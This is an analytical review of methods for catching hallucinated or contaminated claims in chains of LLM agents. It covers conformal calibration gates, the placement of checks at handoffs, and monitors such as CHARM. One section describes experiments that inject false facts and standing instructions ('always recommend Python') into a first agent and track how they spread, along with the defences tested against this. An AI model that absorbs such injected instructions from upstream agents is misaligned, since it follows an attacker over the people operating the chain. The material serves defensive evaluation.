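Labelling takes the most work. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 ungrounded examples, and at a base rate of 6.33% someone would have to label about 300 messages to find them. The ten labelled examples that Guo and colleagues recommend for setting Jev's cut-off would be too few. With 19 examples, the threshold is the lowest of their scores, so one unusual example can determine how strict the gate is.

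The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the lender might have collected. With 99 examples, the lender's actual detection rate could easily be 92% or 97%. The guarantee puts no limit on false blocks, so a gate that blocks everything satisfies it.

### When the guarantee holds but the gate is useless

Sinha used conformal calibration to measure how many grounded answers a gate would flag if it had to catch 95% of ungrounded ones. The main score averaged three measures: the embedding distance between the answer and its source, an entailment model's output, and the share of the answer's words that had no close match in the source.

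| Test | Origin of the errors | Detection rate | Grounded answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Sinha swapped answers between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | Mistakes in biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Natural mistakes by several models | 94.5% | 88% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT wrote plausible wrong answers on request | 94.5% | 100% |

On the swapped answers, a gate threshold of 0.474 separated all the ungrounded answers from the grounded ones. Ungrounded answers scored 0.49 on average, and grounded ones scored 0.11.

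On HaluEval, the average scores were 0.33 and 0.30. To catch 95% of the wrong answers, the threshold had to drop to 0.06, and every grounded answer scored above that, so all of them were flagged too. The gate caught about as many wrong answers as intended, but flagging 95% of all answers at random would have done the same and let a few grounded ones through. With the target lowered to 80%, the gate still flagged 90% of the grounded answers.

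Embedding distance alone also flagged every grounded HaluEval answer, and so did a newer embedding model from OpenAI. Sinha calls this the "semantic illusion," in which a wrong answer can be so close in meaning to its source that similarity can't distinguish it from a right one.

A model judge, GPT-4o-mini, flagged only 7% of the grounded answers on HaluEval, but it caught only 67% of the wrong ones. Comparing that 7% with the 100% for embeddings isn't quite fair, because the 100% was measured at 95% detection. The judge returned a one-word verdict, so there was no threshold to lower, and nobody knows how many grounded answers it would have flagged at 95% detection. Sinha estimates that embeddings would have flagged about 78% of the grounded answers at the judge's detection rate, so the judge was clearly better.

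Sinha's case against entailment models is weaker because the two models tested had no special training for grounding checks. The pair caught 93% of the wrong answers but also flagged 57% of the grounded ones, which is still far too many for most uses. If 6.33% of answers are wrong, nine in ten blocks would stop grounded answers.

Some of the samples are also small. The RAGTruth figure comes from 65 grounded answers, and only about 19 of the 238 WikiBio biographies had no errors. HaluEval's errors are also planted, although Sinha calls them real, so the RAGTruth result matters most for a retrieval agent.

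### Discarding claims until the rest are safe

Conformal calibration can also filter claims within a report. Here a high score means a claim looks well supported. The gate removes low-scoring claims so that, with a chosen probability, every remaining claim has support.

To set the threshold, the operator takes a set of labelled answers and finds the highest-scoring unsupported claim in each. A threshold just above that score would remove all the unsupported claims from that answer. For a 95% target, the operator picks a threshold high enough to do this for about 95% of the answers.

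*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applied this to agents that could search Wikipedia up to three times before answering. The table shows the results for an agent built on GPT-6 Luna. HotpotQA questions need facts from several articles, Natural Questions contains real search queries, and TriviaQA contains trivia questions.

| Questions | Target | Claims kept | Answers with any claim left | Share of those fully supported |
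|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No filter | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| HotpotQA | 90% | 62% | 80% | 89% |
| HotpotQA | 95% | 24% | 36% | 95% |
| Natural Questions | No filter | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 36% | 51% | 85% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 11% | 17% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | No filter | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 70% | 74% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 43% | 51% | 96% |

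At the 95% target, the filter removed every claim from about half of the TriviaQA answers and five in six of the Natural Questions answers. Most of the claims it removed were supported. Of every 100 claims on Natural Questions, about 76 were supported. The filter kept roughly 11 claims, 10 of them supported, so it removed about 66 supported claims along with 23 unsupported ones. An agent built on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B kept between 12% and 39% of its claims at the same target.

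The filter counts an empty answer as fully supported because it contains no unsupported claims, which can make a poor filter look excellent. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found an extreme case in a system that searched in several fixed steps and used GPT-4o-mini. On Natural Questions, 96% of the filtered answers counted as fully supported at the 95% target, but only 10% had any claims left, and just 72% of those were fully supported. Raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the share of answers with any claims left from 65% to 10%, while the share of those that were fully supported barely changed (70% to 72%).

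Much of the loss probably comes from how the score is calculated. Both studies multiply the similarity between the search query and a passage by the similarity between the passage and the claim. Neither similarity measures whether the passage supports the claim, so the score has the same weakness that Sinha found in embeddings. A false claim that closely resembles its source gets a high score, and a threshold high enough to block it also blocks many true claims.

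The small calibration sets add to the problem. Each threshold came from only 30 answers, so the formula for a 95% target selects the highest score, and one badly scored claim could set the threshold for every future answer. At 90%, the formula selects the third-highest score, which may explain part of the steep drop between the two targets. Calibrating on several hundred labelled answers would probably reduce the loss, but it wouldn't improve the score itself.

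The percentages are rough. Each combination of model and dataset had only 60 questions, which Rehman and Yeh split in 100 different ways. Each model also labeled its own answers, including the 8-billion-parameter model used in the Llama tests.

A better score should let a filter keep more true claims. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several scores on short biographies written from Wikipedia pages. A small entailment model that read the whole page did at least as well as language models prompted to rate each claim, and used less than a hundredth of the computation. Larger language models weren't consistently better than smaller ones. But with every score, filtering to a strict target removed many true claims, even though every answer in these tests came with the right source.

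### When future messages differ from the labelled ones

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when the calibration examples don't match the messages the filter later receives. They set thresholds using claims by GPT-4 and applied them to answers by Qwen3-4B. The share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, especially on mathematics problems. Some entailment scores still met the target, but they kept far fewer true claims, and their advantage didn't carry over reliably to other models.

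A harsher test replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones written by GPT-5-nano. The results fell further below the target as the share of false claims rose. Something similar could happen to a lender whose retrieval agent makes more errors after an update. The threshold would stay the same, and the gate's output would not show that the guarantee no longer held.

Adding false claims to the calibration set restored the guarantee only when there were enough of them, and the higher threshold that resulted left many more answers empty. The operator would also have to guess the future error rate. Guessing too low breaks the guarantee, and guessing too high discards useful claims unnecessarily.

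Changes to the search tool can cause the same problem. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, used conformal calibration to select passages before the model wrote its answer. This improved answer quality by up to 6% on some datasets, but the conformal guarantee didn't hold in general, because whether the passages were exchangeable depended on how the retriever was set up.

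Even without any such change, a gate that meets its guarantee on average can do worse on some kinds of report. A gate that catches 95% of ungrounded reports overall might catch 98% of those about small firms like Marlow but only 80% of those about shipping companies like Harrow. If the lender then receives more applications from shipping companies, the gate's overall detection rate will fall. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) adapts the threshold to such shifts and applies the method to detecting hallucinations in short answers.

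Another remedy is to calibrate each group separately, as in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026). Each group then has its own guarantee, but a group with few labelled examples gets a more cautious threshold, which lets fewer claims through. If the lender sees only a few shipping companies a year, it may never collect enough labelled reports to set a threshold for them that is both safe and useful.

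## Checking at the first handoff or at the end

An operator with a chain of agents can check the first agent's report before passing it on, check only the final output, or check at every handoff. Singh and Pawar argue that "when you verify matters more than whether you verify" and recommend adding a gate at the first handoff before any other. Their experiment with a financial chain is also the most direct test of where to check, so the conclusion depends heavily on how they ran it.

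### Four agents and one wrong figure

The first agent, the Researcher, extracts figures from American companies' filings, which the other agents don't see. The Analyst calculates ratios and yearly changes from the Researcher's text, the Writer turns the results into 300 to 500 words of prose, and the Reviewer checks the prose for internal consistency.

The questions came from FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about real filings with expert answers. Singh and Pawar dropped ten that had no numbers to alter and used a language model to expand the other 140 into longer assignments. A program then changed two or three numbers in each finished Researcher report. The 346 changed numbers included 270 dollar amounts, 27 other large numbers and 49 percentages. The program moved amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points, then passed the altered text to the Analyst.

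The Boeing error described earlier, $71.2 billion in costs instead of $63.1 billion, is easy to find at first, because anyone with the filing can look up the number. The Analyst then reports that costs rose 8.3% on the previous year, which implies that the previous year's costs were about $65.7 billion. The true figure would therefore have shown a fall of about 4%, but to find that out, a checker needs both years' figures and has to redo the calculation. The Writer then attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, although on these numbers costs fell.

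Singh and Pawar say that these changes destroy the original claim, so nobody downstream can check it. But the Writer's sentence in their example still includes the figure of $71.2 billion. Some of the later claims based on this error would be hard to check, but a checker with the filing could still find the wrong number they came from.

### Looking for errors without the documents

The first experiment used two detectors on each agent's output. One was GPT-4o, prompted to act as a forensic auditor but given no documents. The other was a program that compared numbers with FinanceBench's answers and evidence passages and with the Researcher's text before the alterations, allowing a 1% difference.

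| Output checked | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by the matching program | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the decline happens when the Analyst and the Writer rework the text. The Reviewer changes little, and the matching program does slightly better on the Reviewer's output than on the Writer's. Singh and Pawar say that every error was detectable at the first stage, but the table shows that 2.3% (eight errors) escaped both detectors there. Their appendix does show that every error was caught at one or more of the four stages.

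The second experiment gave the Researcher's altered text to four more models, again without documents.

| Model | All errors flagged | Dollar amounts | Percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 51.4% | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o (from the first experiment) | 72.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.5% | 69.6% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.7% | 71.1% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.0% | 85.6% | 98.0% |

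A company as large as Boeing could have costs of $71.2 billion, so a reader without the filing has little reason to doubt the figure. Altered percentages may be easier to spot because they clash with other numbers in the same text. Singh and Pawar call the result a structural ceiling and project that even Qwen would catch only 60% to 65% of errors in the final text. They didn't test Qwen there, so the projection assumes that its performance would decline in the same way as GPT-4o's.

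None of the five is among today's best models. A newer one might do better, partly because it may have learned the real figures for large public companies in training, though not those of a private firm like Marlow. The paper also doesn't say how many unaltered figures the models flagged. A judge instructed to look for suspicious claims could reach a high detection rate by flagging nearly everything.

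### Hidden or gone?

In the final text, both detectors missed 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%). A detector can miss an error because the text disguises it or because the Writer left the figure out. The first experiment doesn't separate these cases, so it doesn't establish Singh and Pawar's claim that these errors survived undetected.

The third experiment does, because it searched each agent's output for the planted numbers. In a chain with no checks, 96.8% of them were in the Researcher's text, 92.2% in the Analyst's, 65.9% in the Writer's and 60.7% in the Reviewer's. (The search missed a few at the start because the log recorded them on a different scale, such as 71200 for $71.2 billion.)

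If the first experiment's chain lost numbers at the same rate, GPT-4o flagged 74% of the errors still present in the Researcher's text and 84% of those still in the Reviewer's, so it got better at finding the errors that remained. This assumption can't be exactly right, since the two chains used different models, and the same calculation for the matching program gives a final rate above 100%. Either the first chain kept more of its planted numbers than assumed, or the program also counted their knock-on effects. Still, GPT-4o's drop from 72.0% to 50.9% doesn't prove that errors became harder to spot.

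Searching for the planted number is also unreliable. The final text might leave out the $71.2 billion but still say that costs rose by 8.3%, and the search would then count the error as gone.

It can also find a number that the text mentions only to reject it. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) used a keyword search for planted falsehoods, which flagged answers such as "NOT Lyon, but Paris" because they contained "Lyon". On factual questions, the search wrongly flagged 83% of the answers that a model judge considered clean. Using a model doesn't always solve the problem. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), which studies three agents planning a trip, the judge counted it as a hallucination when an agent reported a teammate's error.

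### Gates at every handoff

The third experiment ran a chain of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents in three ways: with no check, with a check after the Reviewer, and with a gate at each of the three handoffs. Every check was a fixed program that compared numbers with reference values and allowed a 2% difference. When a number failed at a handoff, the gate added a note to the text with an instruction to use the corrected figure. The three gates together added about 0.9 seconds.

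| | No check | End check | Gates at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in the final text | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Errors flagged in time for a later agent to act | 0% | 0% | 76.9% |
| "Correction rate" | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates cut the number of surviving errors from 210 to 56, a drop far too large to be due to chance. But 44 of the 140 reports still contained at least one planted error.

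### Did timing alone make the difference?

Singh and Pawar say this design isolates placement because it uses the same tools at different times, but the end check ran once and the gates ran three times. More importantly, the gates could get a later agent to change the text, while the end check only recorded what it found, so it could have flagged every error in the report without removing any. The small difference between 60.7% and 58.4% must therefore be random variation between runs. The comparison shows that correcting errors works better than logging them, which should be true anywhere in a chain.

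A fairer comparison would use an end check that corrects the report, blocks it or sends it back. In the final text, 58.4% of the planted numbers were still there for such a check to find. In the first experiment, the matching program flagged 67.1% of the errors in the Reviewer's output. Nobody has measured how many errors would have survived if someone had acted on those flags.

Timing would probably still matter regardless of these numbers, because a correction at the first handoff reaches the Analyst before it has calculated anything. If an end gate replaced Boeing's $71.2 billion with $63.1 billion, the text would say that costs had risen 8.3% to $63.1 billion, when they had fallen. The Analyst and the Writer would have to start again to fix that.

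The gates also had help that an operator may not have. FinanceBench supplies expert answers and the relevant passages, and the first experiment's program had access to the Researcher's text from before the alterations. The paper doesn't specify whether the gates had access to that text too. If they did, finding a planted error mostly meant comparing two versions of the same document.

An operator has no clean copy to compare with, so a realistic gate would have to find the right figure in the filings by itself, for the right year and in the right unit. FinVerify, from Guan and colleagues, does something like this with American company filings, but it accepted fewer than half of the correct answers from real search agents.

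Matching numbers also works unusually well on this kind of error. It wouldn't catch a claim like the one about Harrow's debt, where the figure is right but the word next to it is wrong. Singh and Pawar acknowledge that they didn't test errors smaller than 5%, which their gates would probably catch less often, and the 2% tolerance would let the smallest ones through.

### What each gate caught

The paper reports each gate's detection rate as a share of all 346 errors, including those no longer in the text. The last two columns of this table estimate how many planted numbers each gate could have found, based on the paper's other figures and the assumption that a gate flags only numbers still in the text.

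| Gate | Errors flagged | Planted numbers still in the text | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to Analyst | 261 (75.4%) | 335 | 78% |
| Analyst to Writer | 179 (51.7%) | 243 | 74% |
| Writer to Reviewer | 37 (10.7%) | 85 | 44% |
| At least one gate | 266 (76.9%) | | |

By the third handoff, about three-quarters of the planted numbers were no longer in the text. The third gate missed more than half of those that were left, but detection declined much less than the headline rates suggest. Singh and Pawar instead take the 10.7% to mean that 89.3% of errors have become almost impossible to recover by that point.

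The second and third gates together caught only five errors that the first had missed, which seems to support prioritizing the first gate. However, the first gate had already caught at least 174 of the 179 errors that the second gate flagged. In those cases, the wrong figure was still in the Analyst's output even though it had received a note to use a different one. This happened with two-thirds of the errors that the first gate caught.

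The counts at each stage show the same delay. After the first gate, 70.2% of the planted numbers were still in the Analyst's text, compared with 92.2% in the chain with no checks. The difference was larger in the Writer's text, at 24.6% compared with 65.9%. Some Analysts may have ignored the note. Others may have used the right figure but also copied the note and the wrong figure, which the search would count as an error still present.

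Singh and Pawar claim that the first gate is worth more than the other two combined. That is true of detection, but they never ran the chain with only the first gate, so nobody knows how much of the drop from 60.7% to 16.2% it would have achieved alone. A repeated warning may have caused part of the drop. The first gate's notes may also have contributed to it later in the chain, if they took effect only when the Writer decided what to keep.

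Warnings can also fail to correct errors that nobody planted. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude trace the errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Because the study included only failed runs, it can't show how often warnings work.

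### Why the product formula fails

Singh and Pawar offer a formula for predicting how many errors will survive in a chain with gates. They treat each error as passing through four states (raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible) in a Markov process, in which the chance of reaching the next state depends only on the current one. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the shares of errors that the three gates miss, then

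P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%.

The measured survival rate was 16.2%. The paper attributes the difference from the formula's prediction to numbers that the gates missed because their format had changed, for example through rounding. But the miss rates in the formula already include such errors.

The real problem is that the formula treats the gates' misses as independent. If they were, about 37 errors would have evaded all three gates. In fact, 80 did, or 23.1%. The correct calculation uses the chance that each later gate misses an error *given* that the earlier ones have missed it:

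P(all miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first missed) × P(third misses | both missed).

The first gate missed 85 errors, and the other two caught five of them. The last two terms therefore multiply to 80/85, or 94%, and 24.6% × 94% gives the observed 23.1%. This is expected when the same program runs three times, because if it can't match a number at the first handoff, it usually can't match it at the second either.

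Some of the 80 errors that got past the gates would also have dropped out later. If they survived at the same 60.7% rate as errors in the chain with no checks, the survivors would make up 14.0% of all errors, close to the measured 16.2%. The difference is seven or eight errors, which could be ones that a gate flagged but no agent removed, or could be due to chance.

The formula becomes more misleading for longer chains. It multiplies the result by a number below one for each extra gate, so it predicts that enough gates would remove nearly every error. If every gate repeats the same check, the share of errors that evades them all would more likely stay near 23%. A later gate that works differently, such as one that recalculates the Analyst's percentages from the filings, would have a better chance of catching what the first one missed.

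Singh and Pawar also expect more than 60.7% of errors to survive in a longer chain without gates, because each extra agent can disguise them further. But by their own counts, fewer planted numbers were left after each agent.

### Missing figures and false alarms

In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate caught an error, the wrong figure disappeared but the right one didn't replace it. If this happened to a credit summary about Marlow, the decision agent would receive no debt figure and might proceed as if the company had no debt. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value directly into the next agent's input instead of relying on a note, though this is only one way to repair a flagged message.

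The paper doesn't define its "correction rate", which was 54.0% with gates and 26.6% with no check. The right figure must sometimes have reached the final text even without a check, perhaps because the Researcher had stated it twice and the program had altered it only once. The gates therefore added closer to 27 percentage points than 54.

Singh and Pawar report that quality fell by about half a point, from 4.44 with the end check to 3.93 with gates, and attribute the drop mainly to the missing figures. But the end check couldn't change the text, so reports with it should score about the same as reports with no check, which got 4.16. If random variation can explain that difference of 0.28, the drop of 0.51 is hard to interpret. The gated reports scored only 0.23 lower than those with no check. The score also measures only whether a report is consistent with itself, so a smooth account of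 Boeing's nonexistent cost increase can score higher than an accurate report with a missing figure.

The false-positive rate of 0.4%, or one wrong intervention in 266, is even less useful to an operator. The gates caught exactly 266 planted errors, so the count seems to leave out flags on unaltered numbers. If each report contained 30 correct numbers, the gates would have had 4,200 chances to raise a false alarm at each handoff. False alarms seem most likely on the Analyst's output, because a correctly calculated percentage often doesn't appear in the filing.

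### A chain in which contamination grew

Wang also tested a line of four agents, but contamination became more common with each agent. The Planner, Executor, Specialist and Validator were all GPT-4o-mini with different instructions. Wang contaminated only the Planner, using material such as a false fact or an order to always recommend the programming language Python. A model judge then decided which agents' outputs reflected that material. Without checks, the Planner's output was contaminated in 40 of 100 runs, the Executor's in 47, the Specialist's in 72 and the Validator's in 75.

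Two defenses ran at every handoff. Shadow Registry Validation compares new material with trusted reference outputs and rejects material that doesn't agree with them. M9 Adaptive looks for unusual behavior and adjusts its own thresholds.

| | No check | Shadow Registry Validation | M9 Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output contaminated | 75% | 0% | 4% |
| At least one agent contaminated | 78% | 60% | 60% |
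| All four agents contaminated | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Average number of agents contaminated | 2.34 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

With 100 runs for each defence, the difference between 0% and 4% could be due to chance. Both defences clearly worked, but the test didn't include a check only at the end, so it can't show whether early checks are better.

The results hint that a single check at the first handoff would not have been enough. The Planner was contaminated in 40% of the runs with no checks. Its rate should be similar in the protected runs, because the first check comes after the Planner has finished. But at least one agent was contaminated in 60% of the protected runs, so contamination would have first appeared at a later agent in about 20% of them. It may have passed through the Planner without showing in the plan, since an order to recommend Python has no visible effect until an agent has to recommend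 something. The paper doesn't break down the protected runs by agent, so this is a guess.

This may also explain why contamination grew in Wang's chain but planted numbers became rarer in Singh and Pawar's. An instruction can take effect again at every step, whereas a Writer with limited space can drop a number. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini never adopted a false fact over twenty turns but always kept an injected preference, although Wang ran only five trials of each. Much of the contamination in the four-agent chain was therefore probably preferences or instructions. A grounding check isn't designed to catch those, because "always recommend Python" isn't a claim that a source document can support or contradict.

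Shadow Registry Validation needs reference outputs from before the contamination, much as Singh and Pawar's gates needed reference values. Wang calls its results an upper bound. Even with references, it left 25% of GPT-4o-mini's outputs contaminated when the model worked alone. In a version that needs no references, a model checks the output in a fresh conversation, without the contaminated context. Across eight models working alone, this reduced contamination by 20% to 79%, with a median of 36.5%.

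Running the check in a fresh conversation seems to matter. When Claude Sonnet 4 checked its own answer in the same conversation, contamination rose from 70% to 80%, though each condition had only 20 runs. A check at the end by an agent that has read the whole contaminated exchange could have the same weakness.

### Errors that start later

Both chains received their errors at the first agent, which favours early checks. A gate at the first handoff can't stop a mistake that the Analyst makes afterwards. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a mathematical study of how to allocate checks, separates errors that an agent inherits from errors that it creates, and points out that even perfect checking for inherited errors leaves the ones the agent creates.

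Suppose the first agent makes E₁ errors and the second adds E₂. An early gate with detection rate d₁ leaves (1 − d₁)E₁ + E₂. A late gate with detection rate d₂ leaves (1 − d₂)(E₁ + E₂). The early gate is better when

d₁E₁ > d₂(E₁ + E₂).

Suppose the lender's retrieval agent makes 100 errors a year, and a second agent that writes credit summaries adds 40. If an early gate catches 80% of the errors that reach it and a late one catches 60%, the early gate leaves 60 errors and the late one leaves 56. If the second agent adds only 10, the early gate leaves 30 and the late one leaves 44. These counts leave out the extra work of correcting an error that others have already built on, which also favours the early gate.

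Real errors often start early, but an early check may not catch them all. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the typical error entered 18% of the way through, and the typical delay before an error became visible was 67% of the run. *EAIR* (2026), a study of risks in business systems with several agents, followed information about a deal through a sales workflow in which nobody had planted errors. The first summary dropped the manager's stated uncertainty in 94% of the cases assessed. In 96 of 150 runs, the information drifted from the original. The system stopped 35 of these runs at the sales representative's step, 23 while drafting or finalising the email to the customer, and two when updating the customer database. The other 36 got past every check.

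The clearest evidence for checking at the end comes from Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*. They planted faults at every position in more than 100 reasoning, mathematics and coding workflows by changing an agent's instructions, removing its context or replacing its output. Faults in the last agent did the most damage to the final answer, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle did the least because later agents could often correct them. When the budget is too small to check every agent, their system therefore gives priority to the last agent, then the first. This gave higher accuracy than spreading the same number of checks evenly or at random.

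The disagreement with Singh and Pawar is smaller than it looks. If a researcher replaces the last agent's output with a wrong answer, no later agent can fix it, so the last position is bound to look vulnerable. Unlike Singh and Pawar's end checks, Sherlock's can revise the answer. In a mathematics problem, a later agent can often work out the right answer from the question, but an Analyst without the filing can't work out what Boeing spent.

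Both studies suggest that branching chains are vulnerable where the branches merge. Ro and colleagues found that agents that combine several inputs are more vulnerable than others, and Singh and Pawar recommend a gate wherever parallel outputs merge, though they didn't test one. In 50 runs reported in *EAIR*, an agent had to merge a customer database and a deal summary that contradicted each other. It chose the version that committed the company to more in 41 runs and the more cautious one in nine, and it never flagged the contradiction.

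An operator could also measure its own chain instead of relying on a general rule. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, run the same task with and without a planted error and record how each agent's input and output change. For each agent, they fit a matrix M such that

output change ≈ M × input change.

They fit similar matrices for the way messages combine into an agent's input, then multiply all the matrices along the chain to predict how much an error at any point will change the final output. Across different setups, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a regression that skipped the intermediate agents. Giving retrieved evidence to the agent selected by a related diagnostic raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens. That comparison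 doesn't by itself show how much of the gain came from choosing the right agent.

A system with only a retrieval agent and a decision agent has fewer places to put a check. The first handoff is also the last one before the decision, so a check there can use the raw figures and still change the outcome. A check on the decision agent's output comes after the agent has refused Marlow or approved the loan. It can still be worth having if it runs before the lender pays out, because the decision agent might misread a fully grounded report.

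## Keeping each claim tied to its original source

At the first handoff, a checker compares the retrieval agent's report with the source documents. A check at a later handoff misses earlier errors if it compares the message only with the one before it, because a claim can follow from the previous message even when that message is wrong. An operator may still choose this comparison because the previous message is shorter than the source documents and already at hand.

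Suppose the lender's retrieval agent swaps the two years in Marlow's accounts and reports that borrowings fell from £4.2 million to £3.1 million in 2025. A second agent then writes in a credit summary that Marlow cut its debt by about a quarter. If a good checker compares the summary with the report, it will estimate a probability of support close to 1, because the summary follows from the report. If it compares the summary with the accounts, its estimate will be close to 0, because the accounts show a rise of about 35%. Both estimates are correct, but only the comparison with the accounts would alert the lender to the error.

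### CHARM's lemma

Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, formalises this problem and proposes a monitoring system called CHARM. A "cascading hallucination" has to meet four conditions:

- one stage's output contains a factual error
- the next stage receives that output as valid
- the next stage's own output fits what it received but is also false
- the error persists or grows

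Lemma 1 in the paper holds that every output in such a cascade passes a standard detector. The proof takes a standard detector to be one that passes message cᵢ₊₁ when

P(cᵢ₊₁ | cᵢ) > τ,

where τ is a threshold. Each message in a cascade fits the previous one by definition, so it scores highly and passes. Mishra concludes that checks on single steps can't identify a cascade and that a system has to track the whole chain.

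The argument is nearly circular, since the definition of a cascade already contains the property the detector looks for. The lemma is stated for every case, but the proof shows only that the score is "often" above the threshold. Still, the basic point is right for a checker that sees only the previous message.

It doesn't apply to a checker that has the original documents. That checker estimates P(cᵢ₊₁ | D), and the definition doesn't require this probability to be high. The credit summary about Marlow meets all four conditions, yet a check against the accounts could catch it. A gate can therefore examine one message at a time, as long as it compares the message with the documents. This comparison won't catch errors in the documents themselves, such as the director's loan missing from Marlow's accounts.

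### Gates that see only the agents' text

A more capable model can't always make up for missing documents. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove this for a worst case in *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection*. They study agents that write notes into a shared memory, with a gate that selects which notes to keep. A *self-contained* gate can read all the text the agents have generated and analyse it without limit, but it uses nothing else except its own random choices. A *grounded* gate can also observe something outside that text, such as the result of running a program or the state of a simulator.

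The proof uses two environments in which the agents write the same text but the text has opposite effects. In the loan case, the retrieval agents for two companies could send identical reports that borrowings fell, when one company's accounts show a fall and the other's show a rise. A gate that reads only the reports has to treat both companies the same way.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

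- The error lies between 0 and 1 and starts at the same value, e₀ ≤ ½, in both environments.
- In each round, the agents propose a type 0 note with probability μ and a type 1 note with probability μ, where 0 < μ ≤ ½. Any other note has no effect.
- Type 0 notes help in the first environment and harm in the second, and type 1 notes do the reverse. Nothing in the text reveals which environment it is.
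- Accepting a helpful note changes the error from v to (1 − κ)v, and accepting a harmful one changes it to κ + (1 − κ)v, where 0 < κ < 1.

Let e⁺(T) and e⁻(T) be the expected errors in the two environments after T rounds. For every self-contained gate and every T,

max(e⁺(T), e⁻(T)) ≥ e₀.

In at least one environment, then, the expected error is no lower than it was at the start. A grounded gate that observes the error can accept only the helpful notes, which gives

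e(T) = e₀(1 − κμ)ᵀ

in both environments. This approaches zero as T grows.

Accepting a note can't bring both errors below e₀, because it never lowers their sum. If the sum is s, accepting a note changes it to s + κ(1 − s), which is no lower than s because s starts at 1 or less. For example, if both errors are 0.3 and κ is 0.5, accepting a note lowers one error to 0.15 but raises the other to 0.65.

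Text-only gates can still be useful. If most reports of falling borrowings are true, a gate that accepts them all will usually be right. Real errors may also leave clues in the text, unlike the errors in the theorem's proof, and Singh and Pawar's models flagged many planted figures without any documents. The paper that presents the theorem also notes that some text can establish its own correctness, as a complete mathematical proof does.

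For the lender, the accounts are the outside signal, because they differ between the two companies. But they are a weaker signal than the one in the theorem, where the grounded gate observes the error itself, and real checkers make mistakes. In the same model, if a gate accepts a share h of the helpful notes and a share b of the harmful ones, the error settles at

b / (b + h).

With HalluGuard's rates on RAGTruth (h = 90.7%, b = 22.3%), the error would settle at about 20%, compared with 50% for a gate that accepts everything. If the error started below 20%, this gate would raise it.

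The paper's experiments with agents in simulated games show that a text-only gate can help in practice:

| Gate | Harmful notes accepted | Helpful notes accepted | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notes at all | – | – | 0.65 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0.42 |
| Text only | 34.5% | 72.8% | 0.28 |
| Grounded | 6.2% | 85.4% | 0.14 |

The grounded gate halved the error that remained with the text-only gate, but it had an unusually good signal. In a cooking game, for instance, a program calculated the exact number of moves to the next delivery, whereas a company's accounts don't provide a signal that precise.

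### How CHARM combines three signals

CHARM runs alongside a chain with five stages: forming a query, retrieving documents, reasoning about them, using tools and writing the final answer. It monitors the chain with three signals, each of which produces an anomaly score between 0 and 1.

CHARM's first signal is a source check, in which an entailment model compares each stage's output with the documents from the retrieval stage, using a threshold of 0.72. If the output is too long for the model, CHARM splits it into overlapping windows and keeps the lowest score. It also compares the output with a summary of the top three search results, in case the top result is false.

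The second signal is drift. CHARM turns each stage's output into an embedding and looks for sudden changes in meaning along the chain. Like other embedding checks, this one may barely detect a change from "rose" to "fell".

The third signal is confidence, which should catch a guess that a later stage restates as fact. For each stage i, CHARM calculates a confidence pᵢ from the probabilities the model gave to the words in its last sentence. It compares this with an expected value,

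μᵢ = αᵢ / (αᵢ + βᵢ),

and raises an anomaly if pᵢ − μᵢ > 0.15. Both α and β start at 2. After each stage, CHARM adds pᵢ to α and 1 − pᵢ to β.

Applied literally, this rule would flag a model even if its confidence never changed. If confidence stayed at 0.9, the expected value would start at 0.50 and reach only 0.70 by the fifth stage, so the rule would flag every stage as an anomaly. But the signal, used alone, flagged only 3.9% of clean runs, so either confidence was usually below 0.9 or the program differs from the formula.

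CHARM then combines the three scores:

total = 0.4 × source + 0.4 × drift + 0.2 × confidence.

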